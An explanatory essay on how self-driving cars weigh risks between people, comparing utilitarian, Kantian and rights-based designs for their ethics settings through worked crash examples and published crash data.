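# Ethics settings for self-driving cars: regional, owner-chosen or uniform, and Kantian, deontological or utilitarian

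## What is an ethics setting, and when would a car use one?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Engineers grade these systems by how much a person still has to do. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 4, the software drives without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. Nobody yet makes a car that can drive itself everywhere.

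A self-driving car's ethics setting is the part of its software that determines whose safety comes first when a manoeuvre that lowers the danger to one person raises it for another. The car can usually keep everyone safe, so the setting hardly matters most of the time. But it has to be in place before the car sets off, because there is no driver to react. People disagree about who should choose the setting (a national authority, each region, or the car's owner) and what moral principle it should follow.

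Driverless cars are already in commercial use. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas by October 2026. 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) reports that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities, including test sites. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. These are the company's own figures and, as Quartz (2026) points out, they cover only pre-mapped urban roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar gap in a smaller sample. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often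 than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's American competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### How a car chooses a path

A typical driving system repeats a loop several times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, which perception software turns into a list of objects, such as vans and cyclists, each with a position and a speed. Prediction software estimates where each object may go next and how likely each movement is. The planner then generates candidate paths for the car, often many, each with its own speeds. It rejects any path that breaks a constraint, a rule that excludes a path whatever its score, such as a ban on entering a junction against a red light. It scores the remaining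 paths with a formula called a cost function and chooses the one with the lowest score. The car follows that path for a fraction of a second before the loop starts again.

A very simple cost function might look like this:

cost = a × expected harm + b × discomfort + c × delay

Engineers choose the weights a, b and c. Expected harm is the probability of each injury or death multiplied by its severity, summed over the people at risk. An ethics setting can change how much each harm counts in that sum. If an injury to the passenger counts double, for example, the car will accept more danger to a pedestrian to avoid it. A setting can also be a constraint, such as a rule that the car may never mount the pavement. People disagree about whether this approach suits some moral views better than others.

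Not every planner contains a line that explicit. Engineers often use stand-ins for harm, such as a minimum gap to each kind of object. Other systems learn to drive from recordings of people. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, mention one from the chip company NVIDIA that could drive on its own after observing only 72 hours of human driving. They worry that a car trained this way picks up drivers' common habits, including speeding and tailgating. It would also have priorities between people, but nobody would have written them down, and a regulator would have a hard time finding them.

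The loop can also fail long before priorities matter. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her about six seconds before the collision. But the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", so neither the prediction nor the planning stage produced a usable way to avoid her. An ethics setting would have made no difference, because the planner can only weigh people the perception stage has identified.

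### Priorities in ordinary driving

A self-driving car in the right-hand lane may have a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. This example comes from *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the creators of the Moral Machine, an online survey about crash dilemmas. If the car keeps left, the cyclist gets more room but the passenger rides closer to the truck. If it keeps right, the passenger is safer but the cyclist is at more risk. The difference is tiny on any single pass but may add up over a whole fleet. If keeping right added a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the cyclist (a made-up figure), a billion such passes would kill about ten cyclists.

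The same article describes hypothetical crash records for two car models after millions of miles. Among the deaths involving car A, 80% are cyclists and 20% are the car's own passengers. For car B, the shares are reversed. Buyers would probably prefer car A, and cyclists would have good reason to object to it. A habit of driving a little to one side could produce such a record without the car ever facing a dramatic dilemma.

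Following distance works in a similar way. A long gap protects the people in the car ahead and leaves time to brake gently, while a short gap and a hard stop shift some of the risk to whoever is behind. The philosopher Patrick Lin treats decisions about braking, spacing and passing cyclists as moral choices about how much risk each road user bears. In Chen and colleagues' summary of his view, these decisions matter more than the occasional dilemma because they affect everyone on the road every day.

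Crash records partly show how the risk is distributed. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers, its cars have 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Some of this unevenness would appear whatever priorities the engineers had chosen, so the percentages don't establish a moral ranking. A car's planner controls the gap ahead but has much less influence over the driver behind. In the full IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, whereas other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often.

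### Unavoidable crashes and the trolley problem

The other time a car would use an ethics setting is when it can no longer prevent a crash but its path still affects who gets hurt. Writers usually discuss such crashes using the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the familiar version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers use the case to ask when it is permissible to cause one death to prevent several. In one adaptation for cars, a child runs into the road just before the entrance to a one-lane tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or hit the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

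Two other philosophers, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, objected in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor fit for real driving. As Chen and colleagues report the argument, real outcomes are uncertain and a dangerous situation develops over time, so the car has to manage probabilities rather than make a sudden choice between two certain results. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that trolley-like cases are also rare. American roads in 2013 saw 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and presumably only a fraction of those crashes involved a choice of victim. They call it "a grievous error" to build the ethics of driverless cars on such outliers. Newer figures from Waymo suggest these cases are even rarer, since they imply about three crashes with serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58.

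Even when outcomes are uncertain, the planner has to rank one path above another, because each planning loop must end in a path. It might compare, say, a 30% risk of killing the child with a 10% risk of killing the passenger. An instruction to always brake in lane is also a ranking, because it puts braking first no matter who is in front of the car or behind it.

A better objection is that such cases are rare. That is a good reason to spend most of the effort on preventing crashes and on how cars distribute risk in everyday driving. It does not justify leaving the rare case to chance, since thousands of cars may run the same software and would all resolve that case in the same way. Engineers also have months to think about it, unlike a startled driver.

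### Who fixes the setting, and on what principle

A mandatory ethics setting is one that the law requires every car in a jurisdiction to use. A regional setting differs between countries or cultures but is the same for every car within each. If France and Japan each mandated a different setting, the settings would be both mandatory and regional. Companies that operate in several countries would have to handle such differences, and Waymo is already preparing to expand to London, Munich and Singapore.

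A personal setting is one that the car's owner or passenger chooses, perhaps from options ranging from "protect me first" to "protect others first". Philosophers were already debating this idea in 2014. In a robotaxi, the owner is a company and the passenger is a customer, so it matters which of them chooses the setting.

The remaining option is a car with no ethics setting. It has no instruction for choosing between lives and is usually designed to brake in its lane. This design is simple, and braking is probably right in most emergencies anyway, but stopping can sometimes cause harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a failsafe made some Waymo cars stop at dark junctions and wait for remote staff to confirm what to do, while human drivers honked and cut around them. Nobody was hurt, according to *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026).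 A sudden stop could be worse on a fast road with a truck close behind.

Etzioni and Etzioni think that existing institutions can settle most of these choices. Where a law applies, as it does to stop signs, society has already made the decision and the car only has to comply. They would leave choices the law doesn't cover, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, to the individual. This division is sensible for stop signs and hitchhikers, but priorities between lives are harder to assign to either the law or the individual, because the law gives a planner little guidance on them and the person affected may be a stranger on the pavement.

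Whoever fixes the setting also needs a principle to put into it, and three come up most often.

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences and count everybody's wellbeing equally. A utilitarian design would score paths by the total expected harm to everyone involved.

Deontologists hold that people have duties, such as the duty not to kill, that good consequences cannot simply outweigh. A deontological design would write such duties into the car's planner as constraints. Etzioni and Etzioni mention the Ten Commandments and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as possible sources.

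Kantian ethics is a kind of deontology that derives duties from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow and never to treat a person merely as a means. A Kantian design would need a driving principle that passes this test for everyone on the road, including the people it disadvantages.

### The three-path case

An example shows where these principles differ. A car with one passenger comes round a bend and cannot stop before reaching two pedestrians in its lane. Its planner can choose from three paths.

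| Path | Manoeuvre | Who is at risk | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brake in lane | Two pedestrians | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | Steer into a barrier | The passenger | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | Steer on to the pavement | One bystander | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented for illustration. The example leaves out injuries, so expected harm is the expected number of deaths. On path A, two people each have a 0.5 chance of dying, so the expected number is 1.0.

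Expected deaths are an average, which doesn't show how likely each outcome is. If the two pedestrians' chances are independent, path A has a 0.25 chance of killing both, a 0.5 chance of killing exactly one and a 0.25 chance of killing nobody. On path B the passenger has a 0.6 chance of surviving. Paths B and C also have similar expected deaths, and a real planner would be working from rough estimates. If the passenger's true risk were 0.55 instead of 0.4, the order of those two paths would flip.

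The table omits some differences between the paths. The pedestrians are in danger before the planner does anything, whereas the bystander is in danger only if the car turns towards the pavement. The passenger, unlike the other three, chose to get into the car.

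## What would a utilitarian car do?

A utilitarian car would take whichever path has the least expected harm, no matter who suffers it. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gave an early version of this rule as a formula:

expected harm of a path = Σ P(x | path) × s(x)

Here x is a possible outcome, P(x | path) is its probability if the car takes that path, s(x) is its severity, and Σ means "add up over all outcomes". The formula is utilitarian if it counts everyone equally, so that a passenger's broken leg adds the same amount as a stranger's.

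In the three-path case, braking in lane has 1.0 expected deaths, steering on to the pavement 0.5 and steering into the barrier 0.4. The utilitarian car therefore hits the barrier and endangers its own passenger, who would be safe on either of the other paths. If there were no barrier, it would mount the pavement and put the bystander at risk, because 0.5 is less than 1.0. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a crash algorithm that likewise steers towards the least harmful collision, even if that sacrifices the people in the car.

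Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a working planner that is partly utilitarian, combining a utilitarian term with terms for other principles. The utilitarian term averages the risk over everyone the car has detected, which ranks paths the same way as a sum if the list of people stays the same. They compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car itself faced about the same risk with both planners, while pedestrians and cyclists faced clearly less with the ethical planner. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated crashes was similar under both planners, but this result is less conclusive because there were few crashes.

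### What counts as harm

Goodall thinks severity is the morally hardest part of the formula. In one of his examples, an oncoming bus drifts into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash only in the unlikely event that the bus swings back towards its own lane. Good sensors would help the car estimate the probabilities, but not judge how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

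Governments already publish numbers for weighing injuries against deaths. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, expresses injuries as fractions of a death in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). A minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, a serious one as 0.105, a severe one as 0.266 and a critical one as 0.593. The agency multiplies these fractions by the value of a statistical life, a figure based on what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation puts that value at $14.2 million for 2025. FMCSA uses the results to estimate the benefits of safety regulations, not to steer cars. If a car's planning software used these fractions to minimize total harm, it would choose one death over 334 minor injuries.

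They can also change the car's choice in the three-path case. Suppose that anyone who survives hitting the barrier has a critical injury, and anyone who survives being hit by the car has a serious one. Path B then scores 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.593), or about 0.76, and Path C scores 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.105), or about 0.55, so the car now steers at the bystander.

Counting the years of life each person has left can change the result further. Suppose the passenger can expect another 50 years, the bystander 12 and the two pedestrians 9 each. The table compares the three ways of counting with these made-up figures.

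| Path | Expected deaths | Deaths and injuries | Expected years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 1.0 | 1.11 | 9 |
| B: steer into the barrier | 0.4 | 0.76 | 20 |
| C: steer on to the pavement | 0.5 | 0.55 | 6 |

In the last column the barrier goes from best to worst, and even braking into the two pedestrians beats it.

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against a lifelong injury. Their harm score is the estimated probability of a serious injury or worse. If every survivor in the example is at least seriously hurt, paths B and C tie on this score, because each path is certain to leave one person seriously injured or dead.

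They also leave out age, as regulators generally do when they value lives. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued a child's life at twice an adult's. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites thin evidence and the problem that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday. It also quotes two economists on the outcry in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency gave less weight to deaths among people over 65.

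A utilitarian would find it hard to ignore age, since a death at 20 usually means a greater loss of future wellbeing than a death at 70. But Goodall cites American crash data in which a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same collision. Suppose a car must hit one of them, and the chance of death is 0.3 for the older driver and 0.1 for the younger. A car programmed to minimize expected deaths would hit the 20-year-old. If the older driver has about 15 years left and the younger about 60, the expected losses are 4.5 and 6 years, so a car programmed to minimize lost years of life would hit the 70-year-old.

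Another approach is to ask the public. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues develop a function intended to align a car's behaviour with society's values. For a utilitarian, though, public preferences don't settle the weights, because they are only evidence about what makes people's lives go well.

### Why minimising deaths is not enough

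Many writers use "utilitarian car" to mean one that minimises deaths, but utilitarianism counts all wellbeing, including the benefits of travel and every later effect of the car's behaviour. The difference is obvious in ordinary driving, because a car programmed only to minimise expected deaths would never set off. Geisslinger and colleagues address this by adding penalties for delay and discomfort, which their planner ignores when no acceptably safe path remains.

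Later effects are harder to include. A crash may cause grief, lawsuits and fear of driverless cars, and the car's planning software has no time to forecast these in an emergency. If these effects matter, the people who write the software have to account for them in advance.

Act and rule utilitarianism differ here. An act utilitarian judges each action by its own consequences, so an act-utilitarian car would apply the formula afresh in every emergency and follow the result. A rule utilitarian looks for the rule that would have the best consequences if all or most people followed it, and follows it even when breaking it would do more good. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) gives "Do not steal" as an example of such a rule.

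For a car, the rule might be to brake and stay in lane. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) argues that this default would make driverless cars predictable, so that other drivers and pedestrians could adapt to them. In the three-path case, a car with this rule would take a path with 1.0 expected deaths when another path had 0.4. The rule utilitarian assumes that predictability saves more lives in other situations than the rule loses in this one.

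The distinction between act and rule utilitarianism is less clear for cars than for people. An engineer who installs the act-utilitarian formula in a million cars has also adopted a general policy. Even an act utilitarian would have to judge that decision by all its effects, including what happens once the public finds out.

### Why a rule utilitarian might protect the passenger

One reason to reject passenger sacrifice is that it could keep people in more dangerous cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found that people would be less willing to buy a car if the law forced it to be utilitarian. The later version of the study, reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, concludes that such a law might increase casualties by delaying a safer technology.

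An invented example shows how easily that could happen. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and switching to driverless cars would cut them to 200. Suppose also that a rule requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers when this would mean fewer deaths would save another 5 lives a year. If the rule delayed the switch by a year, 800 more people would die, and the rule would take 160 years to save that many. Even a week's delay would lead to about 15 more deaths, as many as the rule would prevent in three years.

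If a car that would sacrifice its passengers puts buyers off, a utilitarian has a strong reason to drop that setting. But people may not act as they say they would in surveys, and someone hailing a robotaxi is not choosing a car to own. The argument doesn't apply if passengers don't know or care about the setting.

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović makes a different utilitarian argument, based on fear. He compares a mandatory harm-minimising setting with a hospital where doctors kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. Most utilitarians reject that practice because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks people would fear the car for a similar reason, since it would kill somebody who happened to be outnumbered. He expects this fear to be more widespread because almost everyone uses the roads.

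An obvious reply is that people already live with traffic deaths without constant terror, and a setting that reduced those deaths should make them less afraid. Bracanović answers that killing hospital visitors could also improve everyone's chances of survival, and people would still be terrified. He may be right about the hospital, but he argues only by analogy that the car would have the same effect, and he doesn't try to measure the fear. The crash figures also count against him, because serious crashes are already rare in Waymo's record and probably few if any offered a choice of victim. People can be frightened of very rare things, but it would take a lot of irrational fear to outweigh the lives saved.

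The risk of error is a better reason for caution. Bracanović points out that followers of the philosopher R. M. Hare would not want doctors to make such calculations, because doctors would often get them wrong. A car's planning software could also get them wrong when it has a fraction of a second to decide and a poor view round a bend. Mistaken swerves may be especially damaging to public trust. In an experiment reported in *Human Biases*, people judged a car that stayed in its lane about equally acceptable whether or not it hit something, but they judged a swerve much more harshly if it ended in a collision.

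*Macro Ethics Principles* describes a well-known weakness of rule utilitarianism. If a rule gives a bad result, the natural fix is to add an exception, and with enough exceptions the rule requires whatever act utilitarianism would. Programmers of self-driving cars have at least one reason to stop early, because each exception makes the cars harder for other people to predict.

### The targeting problem

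Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists. One wears a helmet and would have a 0.4 chance of dying, while the other is bareheaded and would have a 0.6 chance. A utilitarian car would hit the rider with the helmet, who is less likely to die. Goodall points out that, by the same reasoning, it would choose to hit the car with the better safety rating, so the people who paid for protection would be the ones hit.

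His crash data make this look worse. A drunk driver is about twice as likely to die as a sober one in the same crash, so a car that could recognise drunkenness would aim for the sober driver. Women are 28% more likely to die than men of a similar age, so the car would aim for men over women.

Utilitarians can reply that the formula leaves out incentives. If riders learn that a driverless car forced to choose will hit the rider wearing a helmet, some will stop wearing helmets, and more people will die overall. A rule utilitarian would therefore program the car to ignore helmets.

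This reply is weaker than it looks. If the chances of death in ordinary crashes stay the same, and the car picks at random when both riders are dressed alike, taking off the helmet lowers a rider's risk of death by at most 0.2 in a forced choice and raises it by 0.2 in every ordinary crash. Going without a helmet would make the rider safer overall only if forced choices were at least as common as ordinary crashes. They are far rarer, so a well-informed rider would keep the helmet on.

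The reply can still work if riders overreact. Hitting the helmeted rider saves 0.2 expected lives each time the choice arises, and a single extra crash without a helmet loses the same amount, so very few badly informed riders would be enough to cancel the benefit. But the case against targeting then depends on how people behave, and the unfairness doesn't seem to depend on that.

A utilitarian can't object that targeting people by sex or age creates bad incentives, because nobody can change either to avoid being hit. The utilitarian must accept the targeting or argue that public anger would do more harm than saving the extra lives would do good. Engineers can leave such data out, as Geisslinger and colleagues do with age and sex. But their harm model still includes each vehicle's mass, so it assigns a lower risk to the occupants of a heavier vehicle in a given collision.

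### Separate persons and shared risk

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, objected that utilitarianism ignores "the distinction between persons" by adding up harms to different people as if they all happened to one person. It makes sense for someone to accept a painful operation to live longer, because the same person gets the benefit. But in the three-path case, the passenger who dies at the barrier gets nothing from the pedestrians' survival.

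The usual utilitarian answer is to look at everyone's risk before the crash. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, describe a version by the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Nobody knows what position they will be in when a future accident happens. If each position is equally likely, a self-interested person should want the rule that minimises total harm. The economist John Harsanyi had used similar reasoning for the distribution of goods. With N positions and a 1/N chance of each, a person's expected wellbeing equals the average wellbeing, so maximising one maximises the other. Gogoll and Müller also argue that leaving the choice to individuals would make everyone worse off.

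The three-path case involves four people. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would have a 0.25 risk of death if the car brakes, 0.125 if it mounts the pavement and 0.1 if it hits the barrier. The barrier is therefore also the best choice for that person, even if they care only about their own survival.

But this argument depends mostly on the equal chances. Someone who travels by car far more than on foot might have a 0.8 chance of being the passenger, a 0.15 chance of being one of the two pedestrians and a 0.05 chance of being the bystander. For that person, the barrier carries a 0.32 risk of death, compared with 0.075 for braking and 0.025 for the pavement. So the utilitarian rule doesn't lower everyone's risk. Switching from human drivers to much safer driverless cars could lower almost everyone's risk, but it could do so under many ethics settings, so it isn't a reason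 to prefer the utilitarian one.

Hübner and White have a different worry, that the argument would justify too much. The philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery" in which a computer picks healthy people at random to be killed for their organs. The lottery would lower everyone's prior risk of death, because each person would be more likely to receive an organ than to be killed, but most people still find it monstrous.

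The comparison is imperfect because a surgeon who leaves the healthy person alone kills nobody, whereas the car in the three-path case endangers somebody on every path. Philippa Foot thought that the driver of a runaway trolley should steer towards one person rather than five for roughly this reason. Hübner and White would have the car minimise harm among people already involved in the crash, but forbid it from drawing in bystanders. One of their reasons is that a person on the pavement never agreed to the dangers of traffic. The passenger did get into the car, so by that reasoning the car may steer into the barrier but not onto the pavement.

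## What would a Kantian car do?

A Kantian car would follow a rule that passes the tests in Kant's categorical imperative, even if a different rule would do less harm overall.

The best known of these is the universal-law test, which checks whether everyone could act on the same maxim. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, and it has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Kant's standard example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to. If everyone who needed money did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and making them would no longer work. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard describes the test as a check on whether the reasons for an action are sufficient. If needing money were a good enough reason for this borrower to lie, it would be good enough for anyone else who needed money.

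*Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018) interprets the ban on treating a person merely as a means as a ban on treating them in ways they cannot possibly agree to. For example, a lender cannot possibly agree to a borrower's deceit, because the deceit works only while the lender doesn't know about it. In Kant's political philosophy, everyone also has an equal right to freedom, and an action is right only if it is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a shared system of law.

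### Whose maxim is it?

A car has no purposes of its own, so it has no maxim to test. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, treat the software's designer as the driver and test the designer's reasons. Schmidt (2022), in *Kant on Trolleys and Autonomous Driving*, also looks at the programmer, but points out that manufacturers or governments may dictate what the programmer writes. The relevant maxim would be the owner's if the setting were personal, and the legislator's if it were mandatory.

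The choice matters because a maxim includes a purpose. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) compares a murderer with a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient. Both use a knife on somebody, but only the surgeon's maxim passes. Similarly, two companies could install identical braking software, one to protect bystanders and the other to avoid lawsuits. Nobody could tell from the code or the cars' behavior which company had acted on the better maxim.

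The legislator's maxim is the easiest to test because a mandatory setting applies to everyone, whereas an owner has to imagine everyone choosing the same setting.

### Powers's Kantian machine

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, asked whether a machine could run the universal-law test itself. Computers handle rules well, so he saw a rule-based moral theory as a good candidate for programming. The universal-law test looked especially suitable because it is a procedure for producing duties, so programmers wouldn't have to list them all in advance.

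The machine would take a proposed maxim, restate it as a rule for everyone and look for a contradiction. A related paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, describes how it could then classify actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory, where an action is obligatory if omitting it is forbidden. Deciding what should count as a contradiction is difficult, and Powers considers three answers.

The simplest Kantian test is mere consistency, where the machine deduces actions from facts. But this test may be vacuous, since it might rule out only obviously contradictory maxims. Schmidt applies the universal-law test to the trolley problem and finds that the maxim of leaving the trolley on its track passes. Schmidt also finds no convincing contradiction in the maxim of diverting it to save five people, except by assuming that killing the one person is forbidden, which is what the test was supposed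 to establish. The universal-law test would therefore permit a car either to swerve or to stay in its lane.

One remedy is to add background knowledge and supporting rules. Powers's second answer, commonsense practical reasoning, does this with non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. A car might infer that it may drive through a green light, then withdraw that conclusion when a child runs into the road. This is closer to how people reason, but a maxim the machine has approved may fail when it receives new information.

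His third answer, coherency, resembles the way people revise their beliefs. The machine would compare a new maxim with everything it already accepts and give something up if they conflicted. Suppose a car is committed to keeping off the pavement and to never endangering people in its lane. In the three-path case without the barrier, it would have to drop one of these commitments, and logic doesn't determine which.

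Olson's newer version shows how much the test depends on the facts supplied to it. The agent wills a world in which everyone with the same purpose does the same thing, wills to act on the maxim in that world, and checks whether the action would still achieve its purpose. For the false promise, Olson has to add the premise that people believe promises only if nobody breaks them, so a single false promise anywhere would destroy all trust. Real promising survives the occasional breach, as Powers had noticed, so the logic would need to handle words like "few" and "most". Driving has the same problem, because one selfish car makes almost no difference to anyone's safety but a million might make a lot.

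The wording of the maxim matters even more. Suppose an owner's maxim is "I will make my car put others at risk so that I am safe on the roads". If everyone did this, other people's cars would endanger the owner too, so the maxim seems to fail. But if the purpose is only "so that my car never drives me into a barrier", the maxim seems to pass, because everyone could have such a car and each would still keep its passenger away from barriers. Olson admits that a murderer could escape the test by describing the act as destroying a collection of cells. Somebody has to decide which description is honest before the machine can apply the test, and that decision requires much of the moral judgement the machine was meant to supply.

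Kim and colleagues give people and data a larger role. In their approach, the designer uses a moral principle to identify which factual claim must be true for a driving rule to be acceptable, then checks that claim by observation. For example, it would be wrong for an ambulance to use its siren on every trip just to arrive sooner if other drivers would then start ignoring sirens. Researchers could find out whether they would by studying drivers.

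Kim and colleagues also test whether an action is compatible with other people's plans. In their example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. Failing to brake is incompatible with almost anything the pedestrian plans to do. Braking might cause a rear-end crash but might not, so they conclude that the car must brake, even if a rear-end crash is likely.

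This works less well when the outcome of every option is uncertain. In the three-path case, each person has some chance of escaping on every path, so all three paths seem acceptable. Kim and colleagues would then choose the one with the most expected benefit, which is the barrier, so their car would do the same as the utilitarian one.

### Who has the right to the space?

Wright avoids most of these problems by starting from Kant's theory of law. People can reasonably disagree about their rights, and since they are equals, none has the authority to impose an answer on the others. Kant concluded that only a public authority, under laws everyone could consent to, can settle such disputes without wronging anyone. Under what Wright calls the priority of right, that authority's decision then outranks anyone's private view of what would be best.

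Some laws fail Kant's test of whether everyone could consent to them. His example is a law that reserves ruling rank for certain families. A law that made cars protect the owners of expensive models by putting everyone else at greater risk would presumably fail for a similar reason.

Legal duties also suit machines because they concern only outward behaviour. Someone who keeps a contract only because they fear a lawsuit has still kept it. Wright's *Rightful Machines* (2022), the later version of the argument, gives this as one reason to build machines that respect people's rights before trying to build ethical ones. The car doesn't need a motive, and inspectors can check what it does.

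Wright applies the idea to two trolley cases. In one, a person on a footbridge could stop the trolley by pushing a large man on to the track. The law already forbids forcing him to die to help others, so his right takes priority over any private wish to save five lives. In the other, Foot's case, a driver must steer towards either five people or one, and has a legal duty not to kill any of them. Wright compares this driver to a motorist who could safely change lanes to avoid five people stranded ahead. Staying in lane and killing them would clearly breach the duty to drive safely, even though the motorist only carried on as before.

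The priority of right doesn't settle the trolley case, because the driver's legal duties conflict. Wright falls back on violating as few rights as possible, but uneasily, because the one person who dies can still complain of being wronged. The better solution is for public authorities to specify whose right gives way. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright likewise wants programmers to expose conflicts in the law so that someone can resolve them, instead of writing software that works around them.

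Traffic law has already done much of this by dividing up the street. Cars may use their lanes but must give way at certain crossings, and pavements are for pedestrians. A Kantian who follows Wright would therefore begin by asking who has the right to the space the car is about to enter. People without right of way still have a right to life, and a car must brake even for someone who crosses illegally. But lacking right of way can affect who should bear a danger that braking won't remove.

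### Does the car use people merely as means?

Bracanović argues that a selfish setting and a death-minimising one both use people merely as means, which is part of his case for cars with no ethics setting. His argument is based on consent. A customer uses a delivery driver to get a pizza, and the driver uses the customer to earn a wage, but both have agreed to the arrangement. He contrasts this with a plane crash survivor on a desert island who kills a sleeping fellow survivor and eats him. Bracanović thinks a selfish car is similar, because nobody on the pavement has agreed to die so that its passenger can live.

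He thinks it makes no difference if the state chooses the victim. He imagines a machine that freezes time just before a crash so that an ethics committee can decide who should die. If the committee doesn't consult the people involved, it treats them merely as means, however long it deliberates.

But the island case differs importantly from the car's, because the killer needs the other survivor's body to avoid starving. If a car mounts the pavement to avoid two pedestrians, the bystander's death would be a side effect, and the manoeuvre would work even better if the pavement were empty.

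An engineer could check for this by deleting a person from the planner's list of objects and scoring the path again. If the path becomes worse for everyone else, the car was relying on hitting that person. None of the paths in the three-path case fails this check. A car without working brakes would fail it if it drove into a crowd to slow itself down before reaching a cliff. Such cases should be extremely rare, because human bodies do little to slow a car.

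This doesn't make the settings acceptable, though. Schmidt distinguishes between using someone directly, as in the footbridge case, and failing to respect their dignity. Nobody uses the person on the side track, but Schmidt thinks diverting the trolley still wrongs that person. Schmidt also denies that Kant could accept the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful side effects if the good result is large enough. Accepting it would require weighing some people's lives against others', and for Kant a person's worth can't be traded off or added up. So Bracanović may be right that a Kantian should reject both settings, but he needs a different argument.

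Consent doesn't easily justify braking in lane over swerving into the bystander. The bystander hasn't agreed to be in a collision, but neither have the two pedestrians in the lane, so a test that requires their consent counts against both choices. Wright's standard of possible agreement is easier to meet. The borrower's lie works only if it is kept secret, but a death-minimising rule would still work if a government published it, so people could possibly agree to it. A selfish setting that a manufacturer hid because the public would object is much closer to the lie.

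### Applying this to the three-path case

Steering on to the pavement is the hardest path to justify, because the bystander is in a space reserved for people on foot and is safe until the car turns. Schmidt rules this path out completely, relying on Kant's distinction between narrow duties, which leave no room for choice, and wide duties, which leave some choice about when and how to fulfil them. Not killing innocent people is a narrow duty and saving people is a wide one, so a programmer may not make the car steer around a group, however large, if it would then hit even one other person.

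Wright's view leaves a little more room for choosing the pavement. If there were no barrier and the two pedestrians were on a crossing with the right of way, all three people would be where they were entitled to be, and the fallback of violating as few rights as possible could favour the pavement. This argument mostly disappears when the barrier is available, because the car can spare the pedestrians without endangering anyone outside it.

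The choice between braking and the barrier depends on who had the right of way and what the passenger agreed to. Kim and colleagues allow interference with someone's plans if that person has given informed consent to the risk, as a volunteer in a drug trial does. Getting into a car isn't enough to count as consent, since most passengers probably expect it to protect them. They would have to know about the barrier rule and accept it, and a small child couldn't do that.

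The table shows where these views seem to lead.

| | Passenger accepted the barrier rule | Passenger did not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians had the right of way | Barrier | Disputed: barrier on Wright's fallback, braking on Schmidt's view |
| Pedestrians did not have it | Either | Brake |

If the pedestrians had the right of way and the passenger accepted the rule, the passenger has little to complain about. If the pedestrians stepped out illegally, a willing passenger may take the risk for them but doesn't have to, because helping others is a wide duty.

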